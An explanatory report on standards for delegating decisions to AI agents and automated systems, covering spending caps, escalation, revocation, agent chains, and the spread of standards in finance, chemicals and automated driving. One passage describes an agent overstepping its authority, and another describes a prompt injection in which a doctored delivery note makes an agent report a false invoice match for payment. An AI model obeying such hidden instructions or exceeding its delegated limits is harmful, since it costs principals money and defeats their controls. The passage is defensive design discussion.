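# Standards for Delegating Decisions to Autonomous Systems, and How One Company's Rules Become an Industry's

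## What it means to delegate a decision to a machine, and what counts as a standard

Companies that run automated systems write rules about what a machine may decide alone, when it has to hand a decision to a person, and who answers for the result. Banks have done this for trading risk and carmakers for automated driving. AI developers and their customers have recently begun writing such rules for AI agents, which are AI systems that choose and take actions through software to reach a goal someone has set. An agent might book a trip, edit a database or pay a bill.

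Most of these rules begin inside one firm, which can change them at any time. Some spread because competitors copy them, a large buyer demands them, a committee adopts them or a legislature writes them into law. Shared vocabulary and data formats seem to spread more easily than shared limits on what a machine may do. Testing that hypothesis requires defining "delegation" and "standard" carefully, because people use both words loosely.

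### The parts of a delegation

To delegate is to give another person or system limited decision authority, the right to make a given decision without asking anyone first. The person or system given this authority is the agent, and the person or organisation the agent acts for is the principal. For example, a company might assign an agent to accounts payable, the work of checking and paying suppliers' bills. The agent may match invoices against orders and deliveries, and pay known suppliers up to $5,000 per invoice. It must send everything else to a named employee, and its authority expires at the end of the month.

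Of the two permitted actions, matching is easier to undo than paying. Someone can correct a wrong match in the ledger, but may be unable to recover a wrong payment. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), recommends tighter controls on irreversible tasks for this reason.

The limits look simple but can be evaded. If the agent can add names to the supplier list, a rule that it may pay only known suppliers restricts nothing. A cap per invoice does not stop a $20,000 bill from arriving as five bills of $4,000. European payment law deals with both problems in its rules on when a customer must prove their identity with two separate elements, such as a PIN and a phone. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets a payment provider skip that check for a contactless payment of up to €50, but only while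 the payments since the last check total no more than €150 or number no more than five. The provider may also skip the check when the customer pays someone on a list of trusted payees, but changing the list always requires it.

Escalation means handing a decision back to a person because it is too uncertain or falls outside the scope (the actions, resources, amounts and period that the delegation covers). An invoice for $6,200 is an easy case. An invoice for $3,100 from a known supplier with a new bank account number is harder, because it is unclear whether the supplier still counts as known. A clerk would phone to check. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci and Lu observe that older governance rules assumed human delegates who could interpret an unclear instruction or decline to act on it. Software acts as far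 as its rules permit, so the written scope has to settle more cases in advance. Bucci and Lu also want refusal to be the default, so that a payment waits if the system that confirms the agent's authority is down.

Escalating more decisions is not always safer, though. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests start approving them by habit. A $50 cap would send nearly every invoice to the employee, who might well review each one less carefully.

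The authority lasts until the end of the month. Revocation, which means withdrawing it before then, takes more engineering than setting an expiry date. A check at the start of the working day misses a withdrawal at noon, so Bucci and Lu favour checking authority when the agent acts. Even then, a payment can leave just as someone withdraws the authority, and the company needs a rule for whether that payment goes through. According to *Delegation Rights* (2026), revocation should also cancel live credentials and halt queued actions; where revocation does not work, the arrangement starts to resemble handing over the account.

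A bank statement is an incomplete record of a delegated payment. It may show that $4,300 left the account on the 14th, but it will not show whether the supplier was on the list that day, what the cap was, or who had granted the authority. More generally, *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) says that a useful record shows what the principal authorised and under what conditions, as well as the fact that a delegation took place.

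The employee who receives the escalations is easily mistaken for the person who answers for the result. She decides the exceptions, but she may not have chosen the cap, and she never sees the payments below it. A company that blames her for those payments has put her in what Tomašev and colleagues call a "moral crumple zone", where a person without real control absorbs the liability. In California, at least, the company cannot easily blame the machine either. *California AB 316* (2025), reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation or foreseeability, or argue that someone else shares the fault. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

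### When the agent delegates in turn

Suppose the accounts-payable agent passes the matching to a second agent that reads scanned delivery notes well. The second agent needs to read invoices and orders but not to pay anyone, so it should get no power to pay. If the first agent did pass on some payments, the second agent's cap could be no higher than $5,000, and it could pay only known suppliers, no later than the end of the month. Engineers call this narrowing of power "attenuation."

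The second agent's permissions can never be wider than the first's, because an agent can't delegate authority it doesn't have. The company never authorized the first agent to make a $9,000 payment. If the second agent could make one, the first could get around its cap by asking the second to pay. Let S₀ be everything the company itself may do, S₁ the combinations of action, supplier, amount and date open to the first agent, and S₂ those open to the second. The rule is S₂ ⊆ S₁ ⊆ S₀, and it continues for every further agent in the chain.

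Narrowing an agent's permissions also limits the damage an attacker can do. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) describes how an attacker can hide instructions in a document that an agent will process. An attacker who takes over a read-only agent with a doctored delivery note cannot use it to send money directly, but can make it report a false match, which the agent that makes payments then pays. For that reason, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls for a fresh authorisation check at every privileged action and does not accept an earlier agent's output as proof of permission.

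The subset rule doesn't cap total spending when several agents draw on one budget. Suppose the company adds a monthly limit of $50,000, and the first agent gives each of three helpers that same limit. No helper has a higher limit than the first agent, yet together they can spend $150,000 a month. To enforce the company's limit, somebody has to keep a running count across the whole chain. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, covers designs that track shared limits in this way. It also distinguishes preventing a grant from widening as agents pass it on, which cryptographic credentials can do, from choosing the grant's scope, which may still depend on a model's judgement. A second agent's permission can therefore be far wider than its task requires, even when it is provably no wider than the first agent's.

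Revocation also has to reach every agent down the chain. If the company shuts off the first agent but no stop signal reaches the second, the second may keep running unsupervised. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists this as a separate failure.

Responsibility is harder to assign when the second agent belongs to another firm. Tomašev and colleagues propose that liability follow the contracts, so that the company holds the first agent responsible and the first agent seeks recourse from the second. Because software has no money to pay damages, "agent" must in practice mean the firm behind it. For long chains of delegation, they propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either take on full liability for everything downstream or stop and get new authority from the human principal.

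### What a system can do and what it may do

If the agent logs in to the bank with the finance department's credentials, nothing technical stops it from sending $400,000. The $5,000 cap only defines what it is permitted to send. Bucci and Lu stress the distinction between permission and capability because it is easily lost in software. Without working controls, a system acts up to the limit of its capability. An agent that pays a $7,000 invoice has exceeded its authority, even if the invoice is genuine and the payment reaches the right supplier on the due date.

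If a company writes its transfer cap into the agent's instructions, the cap works only as long as the model follows it. Ibrahim and Li doubt that instructions can reliably protect an agent from hidden commands once it has powerful tools. A payment system that rejects every transfer above $5,000 enforces the cap without relying on the model.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe a review procedure at ExxonMobil built on this distinction. Reviewers first rate what an agent can do, from C1 to C5. The rating limits the autonomy level they may allow, meaning how much the agent may do without a person. Within that limit, they choose a level from A1 to A5 by weighing risk, reversibility and accountability. At A3 the agent acts under supervision, and each action must be approved, reversible or otherwise mitigated. At A4 people set goals and constraints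 beforehand and no longer approve individual steps. An agent rated C4 can therefore run at A3, much as a capable employee may still need a signature. Zheng, Dong and colleagues argue that scales adapted from automated driving often merge the questions of what an agent can do and what it may do.

The accounts-payable agent is a little hard to rate under this scheme. Its matching is A3 work, but its payments go out without approval and are hard to recall, which looks more like A4 unless the $5,000 cap counts as the mitigation. It is probably safer to rate the two actions separately.

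### From company rule to law

The international standards organisations ISO and IEC define a standard as a document "established by consensus, and approved by a recognized body" (quoted in DeVaux 2001, *A Guide to Documentary Standards*). ISO's definition is in ISO/IEC Guide 2 (2004), a vocabulary it reconfirmed in August 2024. A company's own rulebook does not meet this definition, but everyday usage is looser, and DeVaux herself writes of "company standards" and "de facto standards". The US Office of Management and Budget's Circular A-119, guidance for federal agencies revised in 2016, defines standards differently. Its definition includes terminology, data formats, performance requirements and management practices, but excludes institutional codes of ethics.

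For any rule, it is useful to ask who can change it and who can enforce it. The last column of the table gives a hypothetical version of the $5,000 cap at each stage.

| Form | Who can change it | Who can enforce it | The $5,000 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company framework | The company, alone | Its own managers | A line in the finance department's rules |
| De facto standard | The firm or group that controls the specification | Nobody formally; a product that departs from it may lose customers or stop working with others | The default in most accounting software |
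| Consensus standard | A standards body, through an open committee and a vote | Nobody directly; a certifier can refuse a certificate | A recommendation in a published standard |
| Contract term | The parties, by agreement | Either party, in court or by ending the contract | An insurer's condition for covering agent payments |
| Law | A legislature or regulator | Regulators and courts | A duty to get human approval above the cap |

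A rule can skip rows of the table. ISO's *International standards and "private standards"* (2010) notes that companies have long written their own standards into contracts with suppliers, which takes a rule straight from the first row to the fourth. Groups of companies also form consortia to write a specification together, as they did for Bluetooth. DeVaux attributes this to the much slower pace of the formal process. Some of these specifications later go to a standards body. The programming language C began at Bell Laboratories and became an ISO/IEC standard.

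The formal process is slower, but it offers procedural guarantees. OMB lists openness, balance between interests, due process, a route for appeals, and consensus, meaning general agreement but not necessarily unanimity. Federal agencies must prefer standards made this way to government-only ones in purchasing and regulation, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. A voluntary standard can therefore become binding without any change to its text. If a regulator copies that text into a regulation and the committee later revises the standard, the old text stays in force until the regulator acts.

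Conformity assessment covers the testing, auditing and certification that show whether a system meets a standard. It also includes a supplier's own declaration, which is easy to make and therefore weak evidence.

### Signing a rule and following it

An operational norm is a practice that organisations follow in daily work and expect of one another, whether or not anyone has written it down. Many organisations can sign a rule without changing much of what they do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues examined how far companies had acted on eight commitments that AI companies first made to the US government in 2023. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence from each of 16 signatories up to the end of 2024. The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple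 lowest, at 13%. On protecting model weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need in order to copy a model, 11 of the 16 scored zero.

Those zeros are weaker evidence of inaction than they look. The companies had never promised to publish what they did on most of the commitments, and a firm may have good reasons not to disclose its security arrangements. Nobody had set up a way to monitor the commitments, so outsiders could not tell whether a company had done nothing or had just not disclosed its work. The Brennan Center had the same problem with the AI Elections Accord. In December 2024 it asked all 27 signatories for more information about what they had done, and 12 replied.

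Better evidence for the invoice cap would come from firms' behaviour, such as payment systems in many firms that reject a $5,001 transfer, logs of those rejections, and auditors who test the cap by attempting one. The evidence would be stronger if firms that never signed anything did the same, and if signatories kept to the cap in months when it slowed them down. A company that already capped its agents at $5,000 changes nothing by signing. Wang and colleagues raise this question of what companies would have done anyway when they recommend that signatories report publicly on each commitment, for instance after six months.

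### Words, formats and limits

A standard may define terms such as "known supplier" or "escalation", set the format in which one computer system records a permission so that another can read it, or set the limit itself, such as $5,000. Two companies can use the same definitions and data fields while one caps its agent at $500 and the other at $50,000.

*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, specifies a format and almost nothing else. OAuth is a protocol that lets a user authorize one application to act on their account at another without sharing the password. The extension adds detail to the application's request. In one example, an application asks to start a payment of €123.50 to a named merchant, with separate fields for the type of permission, the actions, the amount and the payee. The specification sets no limit on amounts, and the designers of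 each service decide which values to accept.

Services can share a format for permissions and still mean different things by it. Permission to "write" may include permission to "read" at one service and not at another, so Lodderstedt and colleagues offer no standard method for comparing two arbitrary permissions. In the chain of agents, a bank that receives the second agent's permission cannot tell from the format alone whether it is narrower than the first agent's. The bank also needs to know how the fields are defined.

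There is some reason to expect definitions and formats to spread further than limits. OMB tells agencies that standards for nomenclature, reference units or methods of measurement, where they are mainly empirical, ordinarily need less scrutiny than standards built on less objective factors. That guidance covers how agencies should review standards, though, and does not measure which ones spread. Most firms can also accept a definition easily, while a cap determines how many people a company must employ to review invoices and who takes the blame for a bad one. In European payments, however, a limit does apply across the industry, because no provider may use the contactless exemption for a payment above €50. A regulator set that figure, and it is only a maximum, so a provider may still ask for the second proof of identity at €20.

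## 1983–2010: Research on how one firm's practice becomes an industry's

Economists have an explanation for why a data field for spending limits might spread faster than any particular limit. A company gains more from a format as more companies use it, while a low limit costs the company money whether or not other companies have one. Field studies of quality certificates, chemical plants and banks only partly support this explanation.

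### Why a format gains value as others adopt it

Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, studied products that become more useful as more people use them, such as telephones. Computers gain value indirectly, because a popular machine attracts more software. In their model, a buyer will pay up to r + v(y) for such a product, where r is what the product is worth to that buyer on its own, y is the number of users the buyer expects it to have, and v(y) is the value those users add. Buyers choose before they know how many others will buy, so the result depends on what they expect. If they expect one seller to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and that seller then does dominate. If they have different expectations, several sellers can remain in the market, even with the same products and costs.

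A smaller game has the same property. Suppose ten firms are each deciding whether to adopt a shared format for recording what an agent may spend. A firm that adopts loses 4 points but gains 1 point for each other firm that adopts, so it comes out ahead only if at least five others adopt. When no firm has adopted, a firm that adopts alone loses 4 points, so none does. When all ten have adopted, each is 5 points ahead and has no reason to leave. Both situations are stable, although every firm prefers the second.

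Five committed firms can lead the rest to adopt. The sixth firm has five partners and gains 1, the seventh gains 2, and the tenth gains 5. The first five take little risk if they move together, because with no followers each still has four partners and breaks even. If free software cuts the cost of adoption from 4 to 1.5, two committed firms are enough. The Model Context Protocol, a format for connecting AI models to outside tools, later spread across much of the AI industry in this way.

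The same forces can keep an industry on an inferior standard. Suppose all ten firms now use the format, and a better one appears that yields 2 per fellow user. Switching costs another 4. If everyone switches, each firm goes from 9 to 14, leaving aside what it spent on the old format. A firm that switches alone falls from 9 to −4, and a firm does better by switching than by staying only if at least five others switch too. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed in a 1985 article that this can keep an industry on the old standard even when every firm would prefer to leave it. In their model, this happens because firms are unsure whether the others want the new standard. If firms move one after another, and each knows that the others want to switch, the first can switch, confident that the rest will follow.

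Firms can reduce the uncertainty by talking in a standards committee before they commit. Alternatively, one firm commits and the others follow. *Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compared these two mechanisms and called the second a simple version of "market leadership". *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) added two more. Firms may choose independently and happen to converge, or they may keep different formats and either use converters or support several formats at once.

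But some useful formats do not spread. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even when the public would gain from it, because it would give their smaller rivals' customers the benefit of the same network. Small firms tend to favour it, sometimes even when it would leave society worse off. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that ownership and contracts can resolve many network effects. In the ten-firm game, the format's owner could promise five firms to cover their losses if too few others joined. If all five believed the promise and adopted the format, the rest would follow and the owner would pay nothing.

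### When the benefit goes to others

Now suppose the ten firms are considering a cap on what an agent may pay without asking. Adopting it costs a firm 4 in reviewers and slower payments. Most of the benefit goes to people outside the industry, such as customers whose money an agent does not waste. Each adoption also improves the industry's reputation, which is worth 1 to each of the ten firms. An adopter therefore gives up 4 to gain 1, and is 3 worse off than if it had not adopted the cap, however many others adopt it.

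| Other firms that adopt | Gain from adopting the format | Gain from adopting the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −3 |
| 4 | 0 | −3 |
| 5 | 1 | −3 |
| 9 | 5 | −3 |

If all ten firms adopt the cap, each is 6 ahead, but a firm that then quietly drops it is 9 ahead. If only five adopt it, each is 1 ahead and each holdout is 5 ahead, so the holdouts have no reason to adopt it, and the only stable outcome is that no firm has a cap.

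The underlying reason, according to Lenox (2004) in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, is that one firm's failure to self-regulate often harms the whole industry and not just that firm, so firms can free-ride on the efforts of others. The firms with the worst records may also be the most eager to join a voluntary programme, because membership shields them from scrutiny. Economists call this adverse selection. Once a firm has joined, it may skip the work it signed up to do, which is moral hazard.

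Restraint can still be profitable if someone outside the group rewards it. If an insurer charges capped firms 3.5 less for cover, the cap becomes worthwhile for each firm separately, and no group of five has to go first. A large customer that refuses to deal with uncapped suppliers, or a court that makes firms pay for their agents' mistakes, can have the same effect. A very large firm may not need an outside reward. If the public largely identifies the industry with that firm, it might gain 5 from its own restraint and adopt the cap alone. King and Lenox (2000) make this argument about Du Pont and the chemical industry in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. A cap can even gain a network effect if enough banks and suppliers start refusing payments from uncapped agents.

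### Coercion, imitation and professional norms

Both games assume that firms know what a rule will cost and bring in, but often they do not. The sociologists DiMaggio and Powell, in *The iron cage revisited* (1983, reprinted 2000), described three pressures that make the organisations in a field more alike. The first is coercion by those a firm depends on, such as a government or a major customer. The second is imitation, which is more likely when managers are unsure what works. The third is professional norms, which people with the same training carry from firm to firm. A company might adopt a $5,000 cap because its largest customer insists on one, because a competitor has one, or because its accountants all learned that payments above some amount need a second signature.

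Limits may not spread as slowly as predicted, because firms can imitate each other. A finance department that needs a cap but has no data for choosing one can quickly copy a competitor's $5,000. Keeping to the cap is harder once it starts to delay payments, and copying it doesn't ensure that the department will.

Guler, Guillén and Macpherson (2002), in *Global Competition, Institutions, and the Diffusion of Organizational Practices*, used the spread of ISO 9000, a family of standards for quality management, to test the three pressures. A certificate covers how a firm runs its processes but not the quality of what it sells. The firm documents its procedures for purchasing, inspection and other activities, and an outside auditor checks both the documents and what the firm does. Certification cost an average of about $187,000 per firm in 1996, but the number of certificates worldwide still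 rose from 46,571 in September 1993 to 271,847 in December 1998.

The study covered 85 countries over those years. Guler and colleagues compared each country with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between countries, and measured possible causes a year before their effects. A country's certificates increased as government spending and foreign companies' investments made up larger shares of its economy. They attribute this to coercion, since many government agencies and multinationals required or preferred certified suppliers. Certificates also increased when a country's main trading partners, or countries with a similar mix of exports and imports, had many of them. The link between countries with similar trade suggests that firms were learning from competitors or trying to keep up with them.

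The evidence on professional norms was weaker. Guler and colleagues used technical articles on engineering, manufacturing and quality as a proxy for professional knowledge. The number of articles per head made no significant difference in the main analysis, though it did in two of the alternative ones. Their proxy for coercion, government spending, is also rough because it includes teachers' pay as well as purchases from suppliers.

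National totals cannot show that any particular customer asked for a certificate. Corbett's *Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains* (2006) provides more direct evidence from a survey of more than 5,000 firms in nine countries. Its results are consistent with certification having spread partly up supply chains, from customers abroad to exporters and then to the exporters' suppliers.

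Although ISO 9000 was expensive, it spread quickly once powerful buyers rewarded it, which fits poorly with the idea that costly rules spread slowly. But it required firms only to document their procedures and follow them, so a certified factory could still set its own limit on faulty parts.

### Responsible Care and certification without change

The US chemical industry tried to restrain its members without such buyers. A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care, a programme that members had to join. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required firms to keep reducing waste and releases, but each firm chose its own targets,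 and King and Lenox note that a drive to use less office paper could have met the requirement.

Enforcement was mild, and a board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but had not expelled any when King and Lenox wrote.

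King and Lenox compared members of the programme with non-members using the toxic-release reports that 3,606 facilities filed with the government from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit. Firms whose facilities emitted more than that estimate were more likely to belong to the programme, as were large and well-known firms. Members improved no faster than non-members, and in some analyses more slowly. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so members could cite real progress even though the programme may not have contributed to it.

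The problem with this comparison is that firms choose whether to join. Those that expected trouble cutting their emissions may have joined to get help, which would make the programme look worse than it was. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were measuring. If local regulators press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, the company has more reason to join, and its Louisiana plant then enters the programme too. Any change at the Louisiana plant is then better evidence of what membership does. The method assumes that cleaner technology in New Jersey does not make it much cheaper to clean up the Louisiana plant.

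Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's data covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. In the raw data, toxicity-weighted air pollution, relative to plant size, fell by 11.8% a year among participants in the programme and by 2.6% among others. After they adjusted for differences between the plants and for the decision to join, they found no reduction due to membership. In several versions of the analysis, participants polluted 7–9% more than comparable non-participants.

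King and Lenox suspected that self-regulation needs explicit sanctions, administered by outsiders who know what firms are doing. They contrasted Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the US nuclear industry's own safety body. The institute had fewer members, which competed less with one another, and a federal regulator could act on its findings. The institute twice gave the regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

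The chemical association made third-party certification compulsory from 2005. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) noted that earlier evaluations of the programme had stopped at 2001 and so could not test the change. The later version of their study, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019), used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 to compare changes in emissions after 2005 at participating plants and other chemical plants. On average, certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) also found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities.

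An average can hide improvements at some plants, and neither study rules out a small effect. Still, firms went through audits for years without a detectable change in the outcomes that had damaged the industry's reputation. Part of the reason may be that auditors can check only what a code requires. If the code sets no limit on emissions, an auditor cannot fail a plant for emitting too much.

### RiskMetrics and the Basel rules

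A bank's traders buy and sell too quickly to ask permission for every trade, so the bank limits how much risk each trading desk may carry. A common measure of that risk is value at risk, or VaR. A desk's 95% one-day VaR is the loss the desk should exceed on only 5% of trading days. If the VaR limit is $2.5 million, the traders may choose their own positions as long as the VaR of the whole portfolio stays below that figure. A trade that would push VaR above the limit needs a senior manager's approval. The bank therefore defines the scope of the delegation with a number instead of a list of permitted trades.

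Losses can exceed the limit. A desk that uses the full limit every day should lose more than $2.5 million on about 5% of trading days, or 12 to 13 of the 250 in a year. VaR does not measure how much more. Such a loss does not mean that the traders exceeded their authority, but 30 in a year would suggest that the model understates the risk.

In its simplest form, the calculation needs only a few estimates. Suppose a desk holds $100 million of shares, and the standard deviation of their daily price changes is 1%. If the changes follow a normal distribution, the loss exceeds 1.65 standard deviations on 5% of days, so the VaR is $1.65 million. For two holdings with individual VaRs of V₁ and V₂, the combined figure is

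VaR = √(V₁² + V₂² + 2ρV₁V₂),

where ρ is the correlation between them. Two holdings of $1.65 million each come to $2.33 million if they move independently (ρ = 0), which is within the desk's limit. If they always move together (ρ = 1), they come to $3.3 million, which is well over it.

The desk's authority therefore depends on statistical estimates as well as the limit. If measured volatility halves after some quiet months, the traders can double their positions under the same $2.5 million limit, even though nobody has decided to trust them with more.

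Major financial firms began using VaR in the late 1980s. In October 1994 J.P. Morgan published its own method, RiskMetrics, in a fifty-page document, along with free data on volatility and correlation for about twenty markets. According to MSCI's *Return to RiskMetrics*, there was little standardisation at the time, and the model became both the benchmark for measuring financial risk and a way of teaching it. By mid-1998 the document was in its fourth edition and ran to almost 300 pages. Smaller banks, institutional investors and companies outside finance also adopted VaR. The free data probably helped, because those estimates would have been expensive for a small bank to produce, and providing them lowered the cost of adoption in the ten-firm game.

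In 1996 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes capital rules for national authorities to adopt, let banks use their own VaR models to calculate the capital they had to hold against trading losses, provided supervisors approved each model. Large banks already had their own models and did not want to run a second system for their regulators, so RiskMetrics alone does not explain the decision.

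The Committee made some choices for every bank, requiring a 99% confidence level, a ten-day period, and generally capital of at least three times the bank's average VaR over the previous 60 trading days. Supervisors also compared each model's one-day figures with actual results. At 99%, losses should exceed VaR on two or three days out of 250. Five or more such days could raise the multiplier above three, and ten or more normally raised it to four.

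Banks across the world came to measure trading risk in similar terms, but each still set its own limits on how much VaR a desk could run. That fits the hypothesis that measures spread more easily than limits. However, the capital rule made high limits more expensive, and it reached the whole industry because regulators imposed it.

The financial crisis of 2008 exposed a danger in banks' use of similar risk models. Many banks had estimated risk from recent, calm years, so their models understated possible losses at the same time. When markets became volatile, measured VaR rose at all of them at once. A trading desk could exceed its limit without making a trade, and the obvious way to get back under it was to sell. Each sale made sense for the bank that made it, but many banks selling the same assets pushed prices down and volatility up, which raised VaR again. The Turner Review, which Britain's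 Financial Services Authority published in 2009, criticised VaR on these grounds.

It is hard to say how much of the fall in prices came from VaR limits, because banks were also losing their short-term funding and many held mortgage securities that almost nobody wanted to buy. The evidence that their models missed the same risks is stronger. In 2009 the Basel Committee told banks to calculate a second VaR from a period of severe market stress and to hold capital against that too, but it let banks set their own desks' limits.

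## 2014–2022: Two standards from automated driving

Banks adopted a common measure of trading risk, but each set its own desks' limits. Automated driving allows a cleaner comparison because the industry tried to standardise a vocabulary and a decision rule separately. A committee of SAE International, an engineers' association, wrote the vocabulary, which describes how much of the driving a system does. Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance cameras that Intel bought in 2017, wrote the rule, which sets how much distance a car should keep and when it should brake. Regulators in the US and China now use the vocabulary or a close copy of it. A standards committee took up the rule in 2020, but the standard published two years later doesn't require anyone to follow the rule.

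### From ten levels to six

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at MIT, published the best-known early scale in 1978, in a report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. It has ten levels, each dividing a decision differently between a person and a computer. At level 1 the person decides everything. Across levels 2 to 4 the computer goes from finding options to recommending one. At level 5 it carries out its choice if the person approves, and at level 6 it tells the person in time for them to stop it. From level 7 it acts first, and the levels differ mainly in whether the person is told afterwards. At level 10 the computer also decides whether to do the job at all.

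At level 6, unlike level 5, the system acts if the human doesn't respond. While a finance manager is at lunch, for example, an accounts-payable agent would leave a bill unpaid at level 5 but pay it at level 6.

SAE's committee needed a different scale, because driving is continuous and a driver can't approve each turn of the wheel. J3016, first published in January 2014, divides driving into steering, controlling speed, and watching the road and responding to what happens there. It classifies systems by who does each of these, and who takes over if the system fails or leaves the conditions it was designed for. J3016 calls those conditions the "operational design domain". They might be motorways in dry weather at speeds below 60 km/h, or one mapped district of a city.

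| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional | System | System | A person, when the system asks | Limited |
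| 4 | High | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full | System | System | System | Anywhere a person could drive |

Levels 2 and 3 can feel identical to a passenger, because in both the car steers and controls its speed. At level 2 the driver has to watch the road throughout, while at level 3 the driver may look away until the car signals the driver to take over. A level 4 taxi that can't handle heavy snow has to park itself safely, because no person is expected to take over. It may still be unable to drive outside its one district, where a level 2 car would keep working.

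In delegation terms, the operational design domain is a scope, and a level 3 car's request for help is an escalation. J3016 specifies a "timely" request but no number of seconds. The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, which countries use to approve level 3 cars, normally gives the driver at least ten seconds before the car starts to stop by itself.

### How one scale displaced two others

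Two other scales came before SAE's. In 2012, an expert group at Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute published five categories, from "driver only" to "fully automated", with none for a car that could drive itself everywhere. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, published its own levels 0 to 4 in 2013. Its top level covered much of what SAE later divided between levels 4 and 5, so for a while a company that announced a "level 4" car could mean different things by it.

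SAE's document included a table that matched its levels to those of the other two scales, which made switching easy. In September 2016 the US Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent, adopted SAE's definitions in its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy. The department lost very little by giving up NHTSA's scale, since neither scale set a required level of safety. Carmakers and suppliers benefited from using the same terms as their regulator. SAE also lets anyone download J3016 for free.

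In 2021 SAE and ISO published a joint edition of the taxonomy, ISO/SAE PAS 22736. A PAS, or publicly available specification, needs less agreement among ISO's members than a full international standard. Safety engineers now cite the taxonomy under that number, as in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025). China also wrote a national standard with six similar levels in 2021.

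The Chinese case also shows that a level does not determine where or how fast a car may drive itself. When the industry ministry approved the country's first two level 3 models in December 2025, it had to decide the speeds and roads separately. One model may drive itself at up to 50 km/h on certain roads in Chongqing, and the other at up to 80 km/h on certain roads in Beijing.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 defines self-driving by whether a vehicle can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it, rather than by level. The definition therefore includes a rough safety requirement.

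### Carmakers grade their own cars

A car's level depends on what its manufacturer designed it to do and expects of the driver, so no road test can establish it. A car that stops at a red light may be level 2 if its manufacturer expects the driver to watch the light, and level 4 if not. J3016 therefore leaves the grading to manufacturers and sets no standard of performance. In 2016 the Transportation Department also left the grading to them, though NHTSA kept the right to tell a company that it disagreed.

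Self-grading matters most where legal requirements depend on a system's level. California requires a permit to test or deploy cars at levels 3 to 5. Tesla told the state that its Full Self-Driving software was a level 2 feature, and let customers try early versions on public roads without such a permit. William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer, objected that Tesla was openly working towards full automation. J3016 classifies a prototype by the level its maker intends for it, even while a safety driver sits behind the wheel, so they argued that the software belonged at a higher level.

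Tesla's position has some merit, because the level 2 label correctly indicates that drivers must keep watching, and a higher one might have encouraged them to stop. But the label also exempted the company from needing the permit. Since 2021, NHTSA has partly addressed this problem by requiring reports of serious crashes at level 2 too, though the June 2025 version of its order still requires more for cars at level 3 and above.

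Another criticism is that level 3 relies on the driver to respond in time in an emergency, which someone who has spent twenty minutes reading email is poorly prepared to do. Sheridan and Toshiyuki Inagaki questioned this part of the definition in a critique forty years after Sheridan's own scale. Defenders of J3016 answer that it describes level 3 without recommending it, and several companies did decide to skip level 3. The UN regulation addresses the danger by requiring the car to stop if the driver doesn't respond, although a level 3 car that can do this is doing some of the work that the table assigns to level 4.

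J3016 defines the level numbers only as labels for different arrangements, but readers can also mistake them for a ranking in which Level 4 is better than Level 2. AI companies later gave their agents numbered autonomy levels too. In 2023, Mobileye proposed plainer terms for car buyers, based on whether drivers may take their hands off the wheel and their eyes off the road. Those terms can be used alongside J3016, which engineers still need for finer distinctions.

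### A rule for keeping a safe distance

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed a rule for how close a car may drive to the one in front, something none of the six levels specifies. They called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. All three worked at Mobileye, where Amnon Shashua was chief executive.

"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" begins by objecting to judging cars by the miles they have driven. It estimates that people cause about one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and assumes that society would want machines to be a thousand times safer. To show that, a fleet would have to drive roughly 30 billion miles, and it would have to drive them again after a change to even one line of the planning software.

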